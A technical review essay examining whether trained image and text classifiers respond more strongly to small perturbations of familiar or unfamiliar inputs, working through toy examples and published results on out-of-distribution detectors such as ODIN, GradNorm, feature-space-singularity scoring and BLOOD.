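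Measuring sensitivity with random pixel noise also differs from measuring it with a change in one feature. Turning the stripes moves the image in one direction v in pixel space, and D equals ‖Jv‖². Random noise spreads over every direction, so the small-noise formula sums over all the entries of the Jacobian. If an image had four times the usual squared response in one of ResNet-50's 150,528 input directions and the usual response in the rest, the sum would rise by only 0.002%. A common feature would show up under random noise only if it affected many directions or a few that dominate the sum.

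For cosine sensitivity, the linear model predicts the opposite of what the forum post claims. Suppose training stops when the network passes on a common component at full strength and a rare one at half strength, so that J is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5. A linear network has the same J for every input, so the plain Jacobian norm is the same for every image.

The image (1, 0) contains only the common component, and the image (0, 1) contains only the rare one. The first has the representation (1, 0). Removing changes along that direction leaves ‖PJ‖² = 0.25, so the mean cosine sensitivity is 0.25σ²/2, or 0.125σ². The second has the shorter representation (0, 0.5), which noise in the common component turns easily. Here ‖PJ‖² = 1, and the sensitivity is σ²/(2 × 0.25), or 2σ², so the less familiar image is sixteen times as sensitive. Real image recognisers aren't linear and needn't behave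 this way, but the example shows that learning common features first doesn't guarantee that the representations of familiar images turn more.

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built a network whose layers keep only the components that vary most among natural images. The layers drop the same components for every image, so dropping them has no special effect on unfamiliar regions.

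Much of the energy in pixel noise lies in directions where photographs hardly vary, and training may do little to control the network's response there. Azeglio and colleagues describe this problem for networks fitted to recordings from the visual cortex. Natural images only loosely constrain the fitted network's behaviour in some directions, and Fisher information can be sensitive to those directions.

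Image classifiers often react at least as strongly to fine-grained noise as to broad changes in brightness. A network that was simply more sensitive to common features should react less to the noise, because photographs vary little in fine detail. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), summarising earlier experiments, describes normally trained networks as most sensitive to everything except low frequencies, which are the broad changes. The training data also matter. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while one trained on the SVHN image collection was sensitive only to low ones. These experiments measured classification errors, which may not track how far the representation moves.

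Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, come closer to a test on whole images. They added random noise of a fixed size, about 4.6 brightness steps, to 48,046 photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured the response with five perceptual metrics, programs that estimate how different two images look to a person. Three of these metrics use deep networks. PixelCNN++, a separate model trained on CIFAR-10, estimated each image's probability. More probable images generally produced larger responses, although one metric responded most to images of middling probability. A simple formula based only on the noisy image's probability predicted the responses with an average correlation of 0.73.

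This result favours the view that networks respond more to familiar inputs, but image smoothness could also explain it. PixelCNN++ gives smooth images higher probabilities than cluttered ones, and people notice noise more easily on a smooth background. A metric that imitates human judgement should therefore react more to noise on smooth images, whatever its training data. When Hepburn and colleagues added contrast to the formula, the correlation rose only from 0.73 to 0.79, which suggests that probability is more than a stand-in for contrast. But images with equal contrast can differ greatly in clutter, and the study did not separate clutter from probability. All the photographs came from one collection, so the study compared more and less typical familiar images. The noise was also well beyond the linear range that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured for trained encoders, so the result may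 not hold for much smaller perturbations.

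## Classifiers that respond least near their training data

Differences that don't affect the label, such as a truck's paint colour, are irrelevant to a classifier. Training should therefore make the network less sensitive around familiar images, where small changes rarely alter the label, and leave it sensitive in the regions between classes. If so, a large response to a small change suggests an unfamiliar input, the opposite of what the forum post predicts.

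The argument covers only variation that doesn't help to predict the label. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier trained on images in which scanner artefacts happen to correlate with the diagnosis, so training rewards the network for using them. If the best prediction changes by ρ per unit of artefact, and the layers after the representation can magnify a change at most L times, the representation must move by at least ρ/L per unit (0.05 for ρ = 0.5 and L = 10). The paper proves a lower limit of this kind for a linear model with Gaussian data, and neither a larger network nor more data removes it. A classifier can therefore stay sensitive to features that a person would call irrelevant, even around familiar inputs.

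### A steep step between two clusters

Suppose each input is a single number x. The training inputs of class A lie evenly between −3 and −2, those of class B lie evenly between 2 and 3, and there are none in the gap. A classifier could give class B the probability

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−3x)),

an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Its slope is 3f(1 − f), which is 0.75 at x = 0 and about 0.0017 at the centre of each cluster. The curve is about 450 times as steep in the middle of the gap, where there are no data, as it is in the clusters.

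Training tends to produce this shape because the loss is computed only on the training inputs. A continuous curve has to rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 somewhere, and if it rose inside a cluster, the classifier would give uncertain or wrong answers for some training inputs. Efficient coding would produce the reverse pattern, with a slope of 0.5 inside each cluster and 0 in the gap.

A single probability can't change direction, so we can calculate cosine sensitivity by using both class probabilities, (f, 1 − f), as the representation. With noise of σ = 0.1, the small-noise formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.011 at x = 0, roughly 800,000 times the value at the cluster centres.

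An input at x = 10 is far from all the training data, but the curve is even flatter there than in the clusters. A detector that flags inputs with large responses as unfamiliar would catch the input at 0 but miss the one at 10. Separating the classes requires a steep response between them, but not everywhere else.

The sigmoid computes the probability from 3x, which is called the logit. The logit has a slope of 3 everywhere, so all the flattening in this example comes from the sigmoid.

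### Moving between training images

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested how a network responds near its training data and away from it. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST handwritten digits 128 times and averaged the results. They then moved an input around ellipses in pixel space and computed the Jacobian norm along the way. Some ellipses passed through three training images of different digits, and others through three of the same digit. A third kind had random axes and almost certainly came nowhere near a real digit.

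The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near the training images. It was higher between them, especially between images of different digits. It stayed level along the random ellipses, but averaging would produce a level line anyway, because no point on a random ellipse is special.

Novak and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of path to distance from the data, since a blend of two 4s looks more like a digit than a blend of a 4 and a 9. But a path from a 4 to a 9 must also cross a *decision boundary*, where the network's predicted class changes, and the sigmoid example shows that crossing a boundary can produce a peak by itself. The blend halfway between a 4 and a 9 is both unlike the training data and close to a boundary, so we can't separate the two explanations with this experiment.

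### Confident outputs and hidden layers

A further difficulty is that Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the class probabilities. A classifier with many classes computes these from its logits with the softmax function, which flattens out when the network is confident, as the sigmoid does. Their appendix estimates the size of this effect. If all logits are equally sensitive at every input, and the classes other than the correct one share the remaining probability equally, then

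‖J‖ ≈ √M (1 − p) √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of classes, p is the probability of the correct class, and M is the average squared sensitivity of one logit. With ten classes, the norm is 0.32√M at p = 0.5 and 0.0012√M at p = 0.999. Confidence alone can therefore shrink the norm by a factor of about 277.

Training makes the network confident on its training images, so softmax could account for the entire drop near them. Novak and colleagues also tried the Jacobian of the logits, but they mention only that it predicted test performance less well, not whether it also drops near training images. Their main result therefore doesn't establish that a hidden layer responds less to familiar inputs.

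Novak and colleagues' second measure covers hidden layers. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and a ReLU network is exactly linear until a change in the input switches a unit. They counted the switches along the same ellipses and found fewer near training images. In a separate 15-layer network, they mapped where the units of the last hidden layer switched across a flat slice of input space. After training, the training images lay in areas with few switches.

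A switch marks a place where the Jacobian changes, but the number of switches doesn't measure the Jacobian's size. For example, the function y = 100x is very steep but has no switches. These counts suggest that hidden layers are closer to linear around familiar images, but the response there could still be large or small.

### Random labels and single test images

Novak and colleagues mainly studied generalisation, or how well a network's accuracy on its training images carries over to new ones. They trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings, including size and training method. Among networks that fitted their training images almost perfectly, those with smaller average Jacobian norms on test images tended to lose less accuracy on new images.

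They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. In one pair, both networks learned the same CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, but the one trained with random labels was more sensitive. Sensitivity must therefore depend on the task as well as on which images are familiar. Random labels likely increase sensitivity because they often put similar photographs in different classes, which forces decision boundaries to run close to many of them.

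The single test images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly ones that the network misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Softmax can explain this, because the class probabilities barely change with the input whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong. By the same reasoning, a detector based on this norm would misclassify an unfamiliar image as familiar if the classifier confidently mislabeled it. Novak and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar images, since their test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones.

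### Stretching in hidden layers

*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied hidden layers directly. They note that an accurate classifier's outputs more or less have to change quickly near its boundaries, so finding the same pattern in the hidden layers is more informative.

They measured the *volume element*, √det(JᵀJ), the factor by which a layer magnifies a tiny patch of input space. If J is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, a patch grows to 4 times its area, and with entries 3 and 1 it grows to 3 times its area. The squared Jacobian norms are 8 and 10, so the two measures rank these cases in opposite orders. The measures can differ far more in a large layer. The last hidden layer of their image network, ResNet-34, has 512 units, so its volume element is the product of 512 stretch factors. Halving all of them divides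 the volume element by 2⁵¹² but the squared norm by only 4. The volume element also ignores the length of the representation, so it is only indirect evidence about cosine sensitivity.

As a baseline, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues analysed networks with random weights and a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. They proved that the volume element in these networks depends only on the length of the input vector, so two images whose vectors have equal length get the same magnification. The activation function determines whether longer inputs are magnified more or less. Familiar and unfamiliar images that differ in overall brightness could therefore differ in sensitivity even before training, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

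In their simplest experiments, the inputs were points in a square and a wavy line separated two classes. Before training, the volume element had no clear relation to the line. After training, it was largest near the line, and in a network with 250 hidden units its peaks followed the line closely. The training points were spread evenly over the square, so high sensitivity indicated a nearby boundary and had nothing to do with how common the inputs were. This pattern doesn't always appear. On a task with only four training points, the volume element in wide networks became nearly the same in all directions around the origin.

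The researchers then trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on MNIST images and blended pairs of digits, such as a 7 and a 6. As training progressed, the volume element came to peak near the middle of the path between the two digits, where the network's prediction changed. ResNet-34, which classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, showed the same pattern for blends of a horse and a frog. The contrast between the boundary and the photographs grew from the first of ResNet-34's four blocks to the last. If cosine sensitivity behaves similarly, the choice of layer matters more than dkirmani supposed.

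Closeness to a boundary and unfamiliarity are again confounded along these paths, but two further checks help to separate them. The volume element varied only slightly among blends of three frog photographs, even though these blends were just as absent from the training data as blends of a frog and a horse. Among blends of three airplane photographs, one of which the network misclassified as a ship, the volume element rose near the boundary created by that error. These results favour the boundary explanation, but they come from two sets of three photographs.

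The second check used digits that another network had generated to be ambiguous. A classifier trained only on clean digits magnified the areas around these images more, on average, than the areas around clean test digits. A detector that treats a strong response as a sign of an unfamiliar input would therefore correctly rate the ambiguous digits as less familiar on average. But ambiguous digits lie near decision boundaries by design, and an unfamiliar image that the network classifies confidently may not lie near one.

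### Networks trained without labels

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained without labels. They used Barlow Twins, a method that trains a network to give matching representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. They then fitted a simple classifier to the trained network's representations and found that the volume element was largest near that classifier's boundaries.

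SimCLR, another method that learns from altered copies of photographs, gave the opposite result, with dips at the boundaries. The researchers suspect this is because SimCLR scales every representation to length 1. This places the representations on a sphere, where straight-line distances may be misleading, so they suggest measuring distances along the sphere instead. Cosine sensitivity essentially does this, since it depends only on angles, but the researchers didn't test whether the dips would remain.

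### Why boundaries differ from common inputs

Both efficient coding and classification can make a network stretch parts of its input space, but for different reasons. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, work out what classification requires. They consider a wide layer with slightly noisy units and inputs that vary along one feature x. To a good approximation, the information that the layer carries about the class is

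I(class; x) − ½ ∫ P(x) F_cat(x)/F_code(x) dx.

The first term is the information that x carries about the class, and the integral is the part the layer loses. P(x) is the density of the data. F_code is the layer's Fisher information, which is high where the layer's response is steep compared with its noise. F_cat measures how quickly the class probabilities change with x.

The loss is greatest where inputs are common, the class changes quickly and the layer's response is shallow. Deep inside a class, F_cat is close to zero, so a steep response there brings almost no benefit, however common the inputs are. Efficient coding doesn't include F_cat, so it makes the response steep wherever data are common.

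If the layer must also limit how much information it carries about x, the best F_code equals F_cat and does not depend on the data density, because a higher density raises the benefit and the penalty of a steep response by the same proportion. In the sigmoid example, F_cat is 9f(1 − f), which is 2.25 in the middle of the gap and 0.005 at the cluster centres. No data fall in the gap, so it contributes nothing to the integral and a steep response there saves no information. The sigmoid is steep there only because its output has to rise between the two clusters.

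Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the theory on a series of 31 images that change gradually from a 4 to a 9. They produced the images with an autoencoder so that each one still looked like a digit. Over ten training runs, the Fisher information of the last hidden layer was highest near the point where the network's classification changed. The cosine distance between the representations of neighbouring images followed almost exactly the same curve after rescaling.

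This test is more direct evidence about cosine sensitivity than the volume element, and its realistic digits avoid much of the trouble with pixel blends. But an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 is still rarer than a clear example of either. The test also followed one chosen path, whereas random noise moves an image in every direction at once.

The peak need not lie exactly on the boundary. According to the theory, it shifts towards the class whose examples vary more, though usually only slightly. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports the same kind of stretching in a simple network whose inputs are angles on a circle. Near a boundary between the network's two answers, a small change in angle produces a large change in the representation.

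### When the nudge gets larger

Novak and colleagues based their measure on the response to very small noise, but larger noise can move a representation more or less than the Jacobian predicts. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) tracked this mismatch by dividing the average squared movement of hidden representations by the value the Jacobian predicts. In trained image networks, the ratio peaks at an intermediate noise level.

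The peak seems to depend on learning something that carries over to new images. It was absent in networks with random weights and in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. The latter network got 89.5% of its training images right but only 10.6% of test images, about the rate of guessing.

Such peaks could reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose the Jacobian predicts a squared movement of 1 for a familiar image and 2 for an unfamiliar one. If the ratios of actual to predicted squared movement at some larger noise level are 5 and 2, the actual squared movements are 5 and 4, so the familiar image now has the larger one.

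It is unclear how often this happens. Szymkowiak and colleagues saw a peak on ordinary photographs, blurred photographs and generated images, though its height and position varied. In the CIFAR-10 networks, blurring the test images mostly raised the peak, while blurring the training images lowered it. So the peak's height changes with the mismatch between training and test images, but blur also changes the images themselves. Because the researchers report a ratio, their results don't show which images moved farther in absolute terms.

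In this study, adversarial training, which means training a network on images altered to fool it, cut the squared movement that the Jacobian predicts for small nudges about 2,000-fold. It also moved the peak to nudges 10 to 30 times as large.

However, a smaller Jacobian doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned to ignore differences within a class. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* compares ordinary and adversarial training for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered the Jacobian norm from 34.58 to 2.99, making the network much less sensitive to small changes. But it also made the classes less compact, raising the average distance between images of the same class, relative to the distance between class centres, from 1.093 to 1.353.

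## Image detectors that expect familiar inputs to respond more

Three image detectors published between 2017 and 2021 use a stronger response as a sign of a familiar image, the same score direction as in the forum post. All three did well in their original tests. What they measure is largely compatible with the evidence that classifiers flatten out near their training data, although their success seems to conflict with it. None of them measures how far random noise turns a representation.

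### ODIN's step towards higher confidence

A classifier's highest class probability is the usual baseline for detecting unfamiliar images, and it tends to be higher for familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to this baseline.

One change is to divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities:

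Sᵢ(x) = e^(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)/T),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. Networks train with T = 1, but ODIN works best with a large T such as 1,000, which brings all the probabilities close together.

The other change is a small nudge to the image:

x̃ = x − ε sign(−∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x)),

where ŷ is the predicted class and ε is the size of the nudge. The two minus signs cancel, so each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the network's confidence. ODIN then computes the highest probability for the nudged image and flags the image as unfamiliar if this is low.

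For small ε, the nudge has the effect

log S_ŷ(x̃) ≈ log S_ŷ(x) + ε‖∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x)‖₁,

where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. If an image had two pixels with gradients 0.5 and −0.2, a nudge of ε = 0.01 would raise the log-probability by 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. Images with larger gradients therefore gain more confidence. Liang and colleagues found that the gradients were generally larger for CIFAR-10 photographs than for most unfamiliar images, even when they compared images with equal confidence. Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, found a similar separation in a CIFAR-10 network of their own.

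In the reported results, a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 34.7% of images cropped from TinyImageNet with the baseline, but only 4.3% with ODIN. The AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.991. ODIN's advantage nearly disappeared when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data. For a network trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and tested on the other 20, the share of wrongly accepted images fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

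According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally improves the separation more than the nudge does. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar collection. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this gives a separate ε for every collection in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but someone who has only the network's weights has to use a default value. Begon and Geurts used ε = 0.0008.

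### Gradients of probabilities and of logits

The temperature also explains how ODIN's gradients can be large where Novak and colleagues found small ones. The gradient in ODIN's formula equals

∇ₓ log S_ŷ = (∇f_ŷ − Σⱼ Sⱼ∇fⱼ) / T.

At T = 1, a confident network has S_ŷ close to 1, so the two terms nearly cancel and the gradient is close to zero. At T = 1,000, every Sⱼ is close to one over the number of classes. The gradient then describes how quickly the gap between the top logit and the average logit changes, and high confidence no longer brings it close to zero. Novak and colleagues measured probabilities at T = 1, so both results can hold for the same network.

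A large logit gradient doesn't imply that the representation's direction changes much, because doubling both the activations and their rates of change doubles the logit gradients but leaves cosine sensitivity the same.

### Unfamiliar images near one point

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report an effect closer to the "pinching" in the forum post. They found that a trained network's feature vectors for unfamiliar images gather near a single point F\*, which they call the feature space singularity. They estimate F\* by averaging the features of uniform random noise images, then score each image by its distance from F\*. A large distance indicates a familiar image.

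Their explanation starts with the random weights that a network has before training, when the features of nearly all images lie close together. Training moves the features of the training images apart to reduce the loss. Because all images share the same weights, it also moves the features of other images. If F(x) is the feature vector of image x, θ the weights and L the loss, then

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) ∂L/∂F(xₘ),

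Θ(x, xₘ) = (∂F(x)/∂θ)(∂F(xₘ)/∂θ)ᵀ.

The sum is over the training images xₘ. The *kernel* Θ measures how strongly a weight change that moves the features of xₘ also moves those of x. If there is only one training image, and its kernel is 1 with one new image and 0.1 with another, the first new image's features move ten times as fast as the second's. If the kernel is small for unfamiliar images, their features stay near their starting point.

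The kernel stays constant during training only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that its value shrinks with distance from the training images, as with many standard kernels, but they don't prove this for real networks.

Their experiments fit the explanation. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. The features of both kinds of image started out close together, but training moved the digit features away from F\* while the clothing features stayed near it. In a network trained on celebrity faces, the images nearest F\* were not faces. Low-quality faces were farther away, and high-quality faces were farther still.

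The full detector also did well in benchmarks, but those results are weaker evidence for the explanation. It combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted to a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar images, and it slightly changes each input image, as ODIN does.

### Closeness and local slope

A network can respond strongly to small changes in unfamiliar images even if it maps them all close to one point. Suppose a feature equals x for familiar inputs and 0.01 sin(1000x) for unfamiliar ones. The feature stays within 0.01 of zero for all unfamiliar inputs, but its slope there reaches 10, compared with 1 for familiar inputs.

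Even a smooth kernel doesn't make the slope largest at the training data. Suppose there is one training image, and the distance of an image's features from F\* is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the image's distance from the training image. The table ignores any slope the network had before training.

| d | Distance from F\* | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
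| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The distance from F\* falls steadily as images become less familiar, but its slope is zero at the training image, rises at moderate distances and then fades. A detector that treated a weak response as a sign of unfamiliarity would correctly flag very distant images, but it would rate moderately unfamiliar ones as more familiar than the training image. This is only an illustration, since real networks have many training images and more complicated kernels, but it shows that the kernel argument is compatible with flattening near the data.

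Cosine sensitivity also depends on where F\* lies relative to the origin. If F\* is at (10, 0) and all unfamiliar features are within 0.5 of it, their directions differ by at most about 6 degrees. If F\* is at the origin, they can point in any direction, and a tiny movement can change their direction a lot. Huang, Li and colleagues give good evidence that unfamiliar images lie close together in feature space, but they didn't measure the response to small random changes around each image.

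### GradNorm and the size of the features

GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), compares the network's class probabilities with a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability. It then calculates how quickly the mismatch would change with the last layer's weights, rather than with the input. The score is the 1-norm of this gradient, and a high score indicates a familiar image.

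With T = 1, the score simplifies to

‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|,

where h is the list of activations entering the last layer, pₖ is the probability of class k and C is the number of classes. The left-hand factor is the size of the features, and the right-hand factor is large when the network is confident. One ordinary run of the network supplies both. Neither involves the input Jacobian, so the formula contains no information about what would happen if the pixels changed.

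For example, let h = (3, 4) and let the probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the score would be 7 × 0.2 = 1.4.

Whether confident or uncertain predictions score higher depends on the target. If the target gives the predicted class a probability of 1 instead of being uniform, the scores in the example swap, so the confident prediction scores 1.4 and the uncertain one 5.6. In Huang, Geng and Li's experiments, familiar images likewise had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones under this second target. Saying that gradients are larger for familiar images therefore means little without specifying the loss.

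The size of the features alone helped distinguish ImageNet images from four collections of unfamiliar images, with an average AUROC of 0.747. The confidence factor alone did better, at 0.817, and the product of the two reached 0.863.

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue that the gradient contributes nothing beyond these two factors. On small image collections, the confidence factor alone got an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for the full GradNorm score. On ImageNet, they replaced the confidence factor with the energy score, a different summary of the logits. The energy score multiplied by the size of the features got 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm in their tests.

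Begon and Geurts explain why familiar images might have longer feature vectors. The logit of the predicted class is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of that class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, plus a constant. Training raises this logit for familiar images, which favours long feature vectors and small angles. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the median feature vector length was 6.34 for CIFAR-10 test images and 6.02 for TinyImageNet images, although the two groups overlapped heavily.

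Under the small-noise formula, longer feature vectors have lower cosine sensitivity. If nothing else differed, the median feature length for familiar inputs would give a sensitivity about 10% lower than the median for unfamiliar inputs. The part of GradNorm that comes from feature size is therefore evidence against the forum post's prediction, even though both scores are nominally supposed to be higher for familiar inputs.

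### Chosen directions and random noise

ODIN is the best evidence of the three for a stronger response to familiar images, because it changes the input. But it chooses the direction of that change to raise the log-probability, which has a much larger effect than random noise. Suppose all n pixel values affect the log-probability equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. Changing each value by ε in the direction that raises the log-probability makes all n effects add up. With random noise of standard deviation ε, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in log-probability is smaller by a factor of √n. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

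*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the difference between chosen and random perturbations with networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. In the median network, a small chosen perturbation changed the predicted class for about 90% of test images. The researchers also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images, up to five times as long as the chosen one. The predicted class changed under at least one random perturbation for only 2.6% of the vulnerable images.

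This happens because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so a step along it moves the image only slightly towards the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for an image near a flat boundary, the chance that a random step crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Random noise may therefore miss the steep direction that ODIN uses, while picking up weaker responses in thousands of other directions. Suppose the representation of a familiar CIFAR-10 image moves by 10 per unit of input change along the one direction that strongly affects confidence and by 0.1 along each of the 3,071 others, while the rates for an unfamiliar image are 5 and 0.3. A change along the first direction moves the familiar representation twice as far as the unfamiliar one. Random noise moves the unfamiliar representation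 farther, because the response to noise depends on the sum of the squared rates, which is about 131 for the familiar image and 301 for the unfamiliar one.

Training rewards a classifier for responding strongly to features that identify the class and, if the argument for flattening is right, weakly to everything else. At familiar images, ODIN could plausibly then measure a steeper slope in the useful directions, while a detector based on random noise would measure a smaller average response. Both results would be correct, even though the two scores move in opposite directions. This pattern is a hypothesis, because Liang and colleagues measured only the gradient of the confidence.

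Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose directions with the opposite effect. They find the directions in which familiar images' features hardly vary and perturb an image's features only along those. Unfamiliar images move more, so a large movement indicates an unfamiliar image.

The reversal follows almost directly from the choice of directions, because the method rescales the part of the feature vector that lies along them. Suppose a familiar input has the feature vector (5, 1) and an unfamiliar one has (4, 3). Increasing the first number by 10% moves the familiar vector more (0.5 versus 0.4), while increasing the second by 10% moves the unfamiliar vector more (0.3 versus 0.1). Because the method perturbs the features themselves, it doesn't measure how steeply the network responds to changes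 in pixels.

### Rankings in recent comparisons

Neither ODIN nor GradNorm is among the strongest detectors in recent comparisons. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results for networks trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. On unfamiliar images close to the training data, the plain confidence baseline wrongly accepted 54.8%, ODIN 66.8% and GradNorm 82.7%. On more distant images, the figures were 35.4%, 34.2% and 66.5%. Compared with the baseline, ODIN's nudge and temperature helped slightly on distant images but hurt on close ones.

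*Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports mean AUROCs of 0.862 for the baseline, 0.863 for ODIN and 0.703 for GradNorm on distant images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, GradNorm scored only 0.576, not much better than guessing. Its good results on ImageNet evidently don't carry over to every network and dataset.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 22 scores, including GradNorm but not ODIN. The best scores varied with the network and with how different the unfamiliar images were from the familiar ones. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, GradNorm reached the top group in only one case, for images far from TinyImageNet. Scores that use gradients tended to be more competitive when the features of each class were less tightly clustered, which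 suggests that a score's success on one network is a poor guide to its success on another.

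## Text classifiers whose layers respond less to familiar text

Like dkirmani's method, BLOOD, a detector of unfamiliar text by Jelenić and colleagues, needs only a trained network, but it treats a strong response as a sign that the text is unfamiliar. Its AUROC was above 0.5 in every test on language models, though only barely in a few. There is weaker evidence for the explanation of why it works than for its performance.

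### The steepness of one layer

The language models in these tests have twelve layers, each of which transforms the representation of a text. Lower layers mostly encode grammar and word forms, and higher ones encode meaning. Jelenić and colleagues expected the layers to be smoother on familiar text because a network learns a natural progression between these levels that unfamiliar text doesn't fit.

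Jelenić and colleagues measure how strongly a layer responds to changes in its input with ‖J‖², the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian between one layer and the next. One version of their method, BLOOD, averages this number over all the layers. The other uses only the last layer, where they expected the largest difference between familiar and unfamiliar text because upper layers depend most on the task.

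### An estimate from random vectors

A representation in these models has 768 activations, so the Jacobian between two layers has 589,824 entries, and computing it column by column takes 768 passes through the layer. BLOOD estimates the sum of squares instead. It draws two random vectors, v for the layer's input and w for its output, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

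average of (wᵀJv)² = ‖J‖².

Jv is the change in the output when the input moves along v. Averaging its squared length over many random v gives ‖J‖², as in the small-noise formula. Multiplying by wᵀ keeps only the part of that change along w, and averaging the square over many random w recovers the full squared length. *Norm and trace estimation with random rank-one vectors* (Bujanović and Kressner, 2020) already contained the proof.

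For example, let J be diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so that ‖J‖² = 5, and let a coin flip set each entry of v and w to 1 or −1. Then wᵀJv = w₁v₁ + 2w₂v₂. Half the time the two terms have the same sign and (wᵀJv)² is 9; otherwise it is 1. Its average is therefore 5, which equals ‖J‖².

BLOOD uses Gaussian vectors and averages over 50 pairs, which leaves the estimate with a standard deviation of 20% to 40% of the true value, depending on how evenly the layer responds to different directions. If the true values for two texts differ by only 10%, the estimates will often rank them in the wrong order. This error tends to pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so an exact calculation might do somewhat better than the published results. Jelenić and colleagues note that the squared length of Jv, without w, is a less noisy estimate where computing it takes little compute. In the example above, it equals 5 every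 time.

### Results on eight classification tasks

Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models with 125 and 110 million parameters that had already been trained on large amounts of general English. They trained both models further (fine-tuned them) on eight classification datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. For unfamiliar text, they used sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied collection for testing language models. These sentences were unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data, since the models had probably been trained on plenty of similar English before. The experiments therefore test only whether BLOOD can recognise the most recent training data, rather than everything a model has learned from.

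The table gives AUROCs for the last-layer version on five of the datasets. "Confidence" is the baseline that uses the highest class probability. "Mahalanobis" measures the distance from a representation to the nearest class of training examples, adjusted for the spread of each class. It needs the training data.

| Familiar texts | RoBERTa: BLOOD | Confidence | Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: BLOOD | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
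|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigPatent (patent summaries) | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.983 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.932 | 0.891 | 0.984 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.955 |
| TREC (short questions) | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.738 | 0.789 |
| AG News | 0.620 | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.768 | 0.861 |

Across eight datasets and two models, the last-layer version of BLOOD beat every competitor that needs no training data in ten of sixteen cases, seven of them with ELECTRA. Mahalanobis distance, which does need training data, beat it in every case except ELECTRA on TREC, so it is the better choice when that data is available. BLOOD is intended for people who don't have the data.

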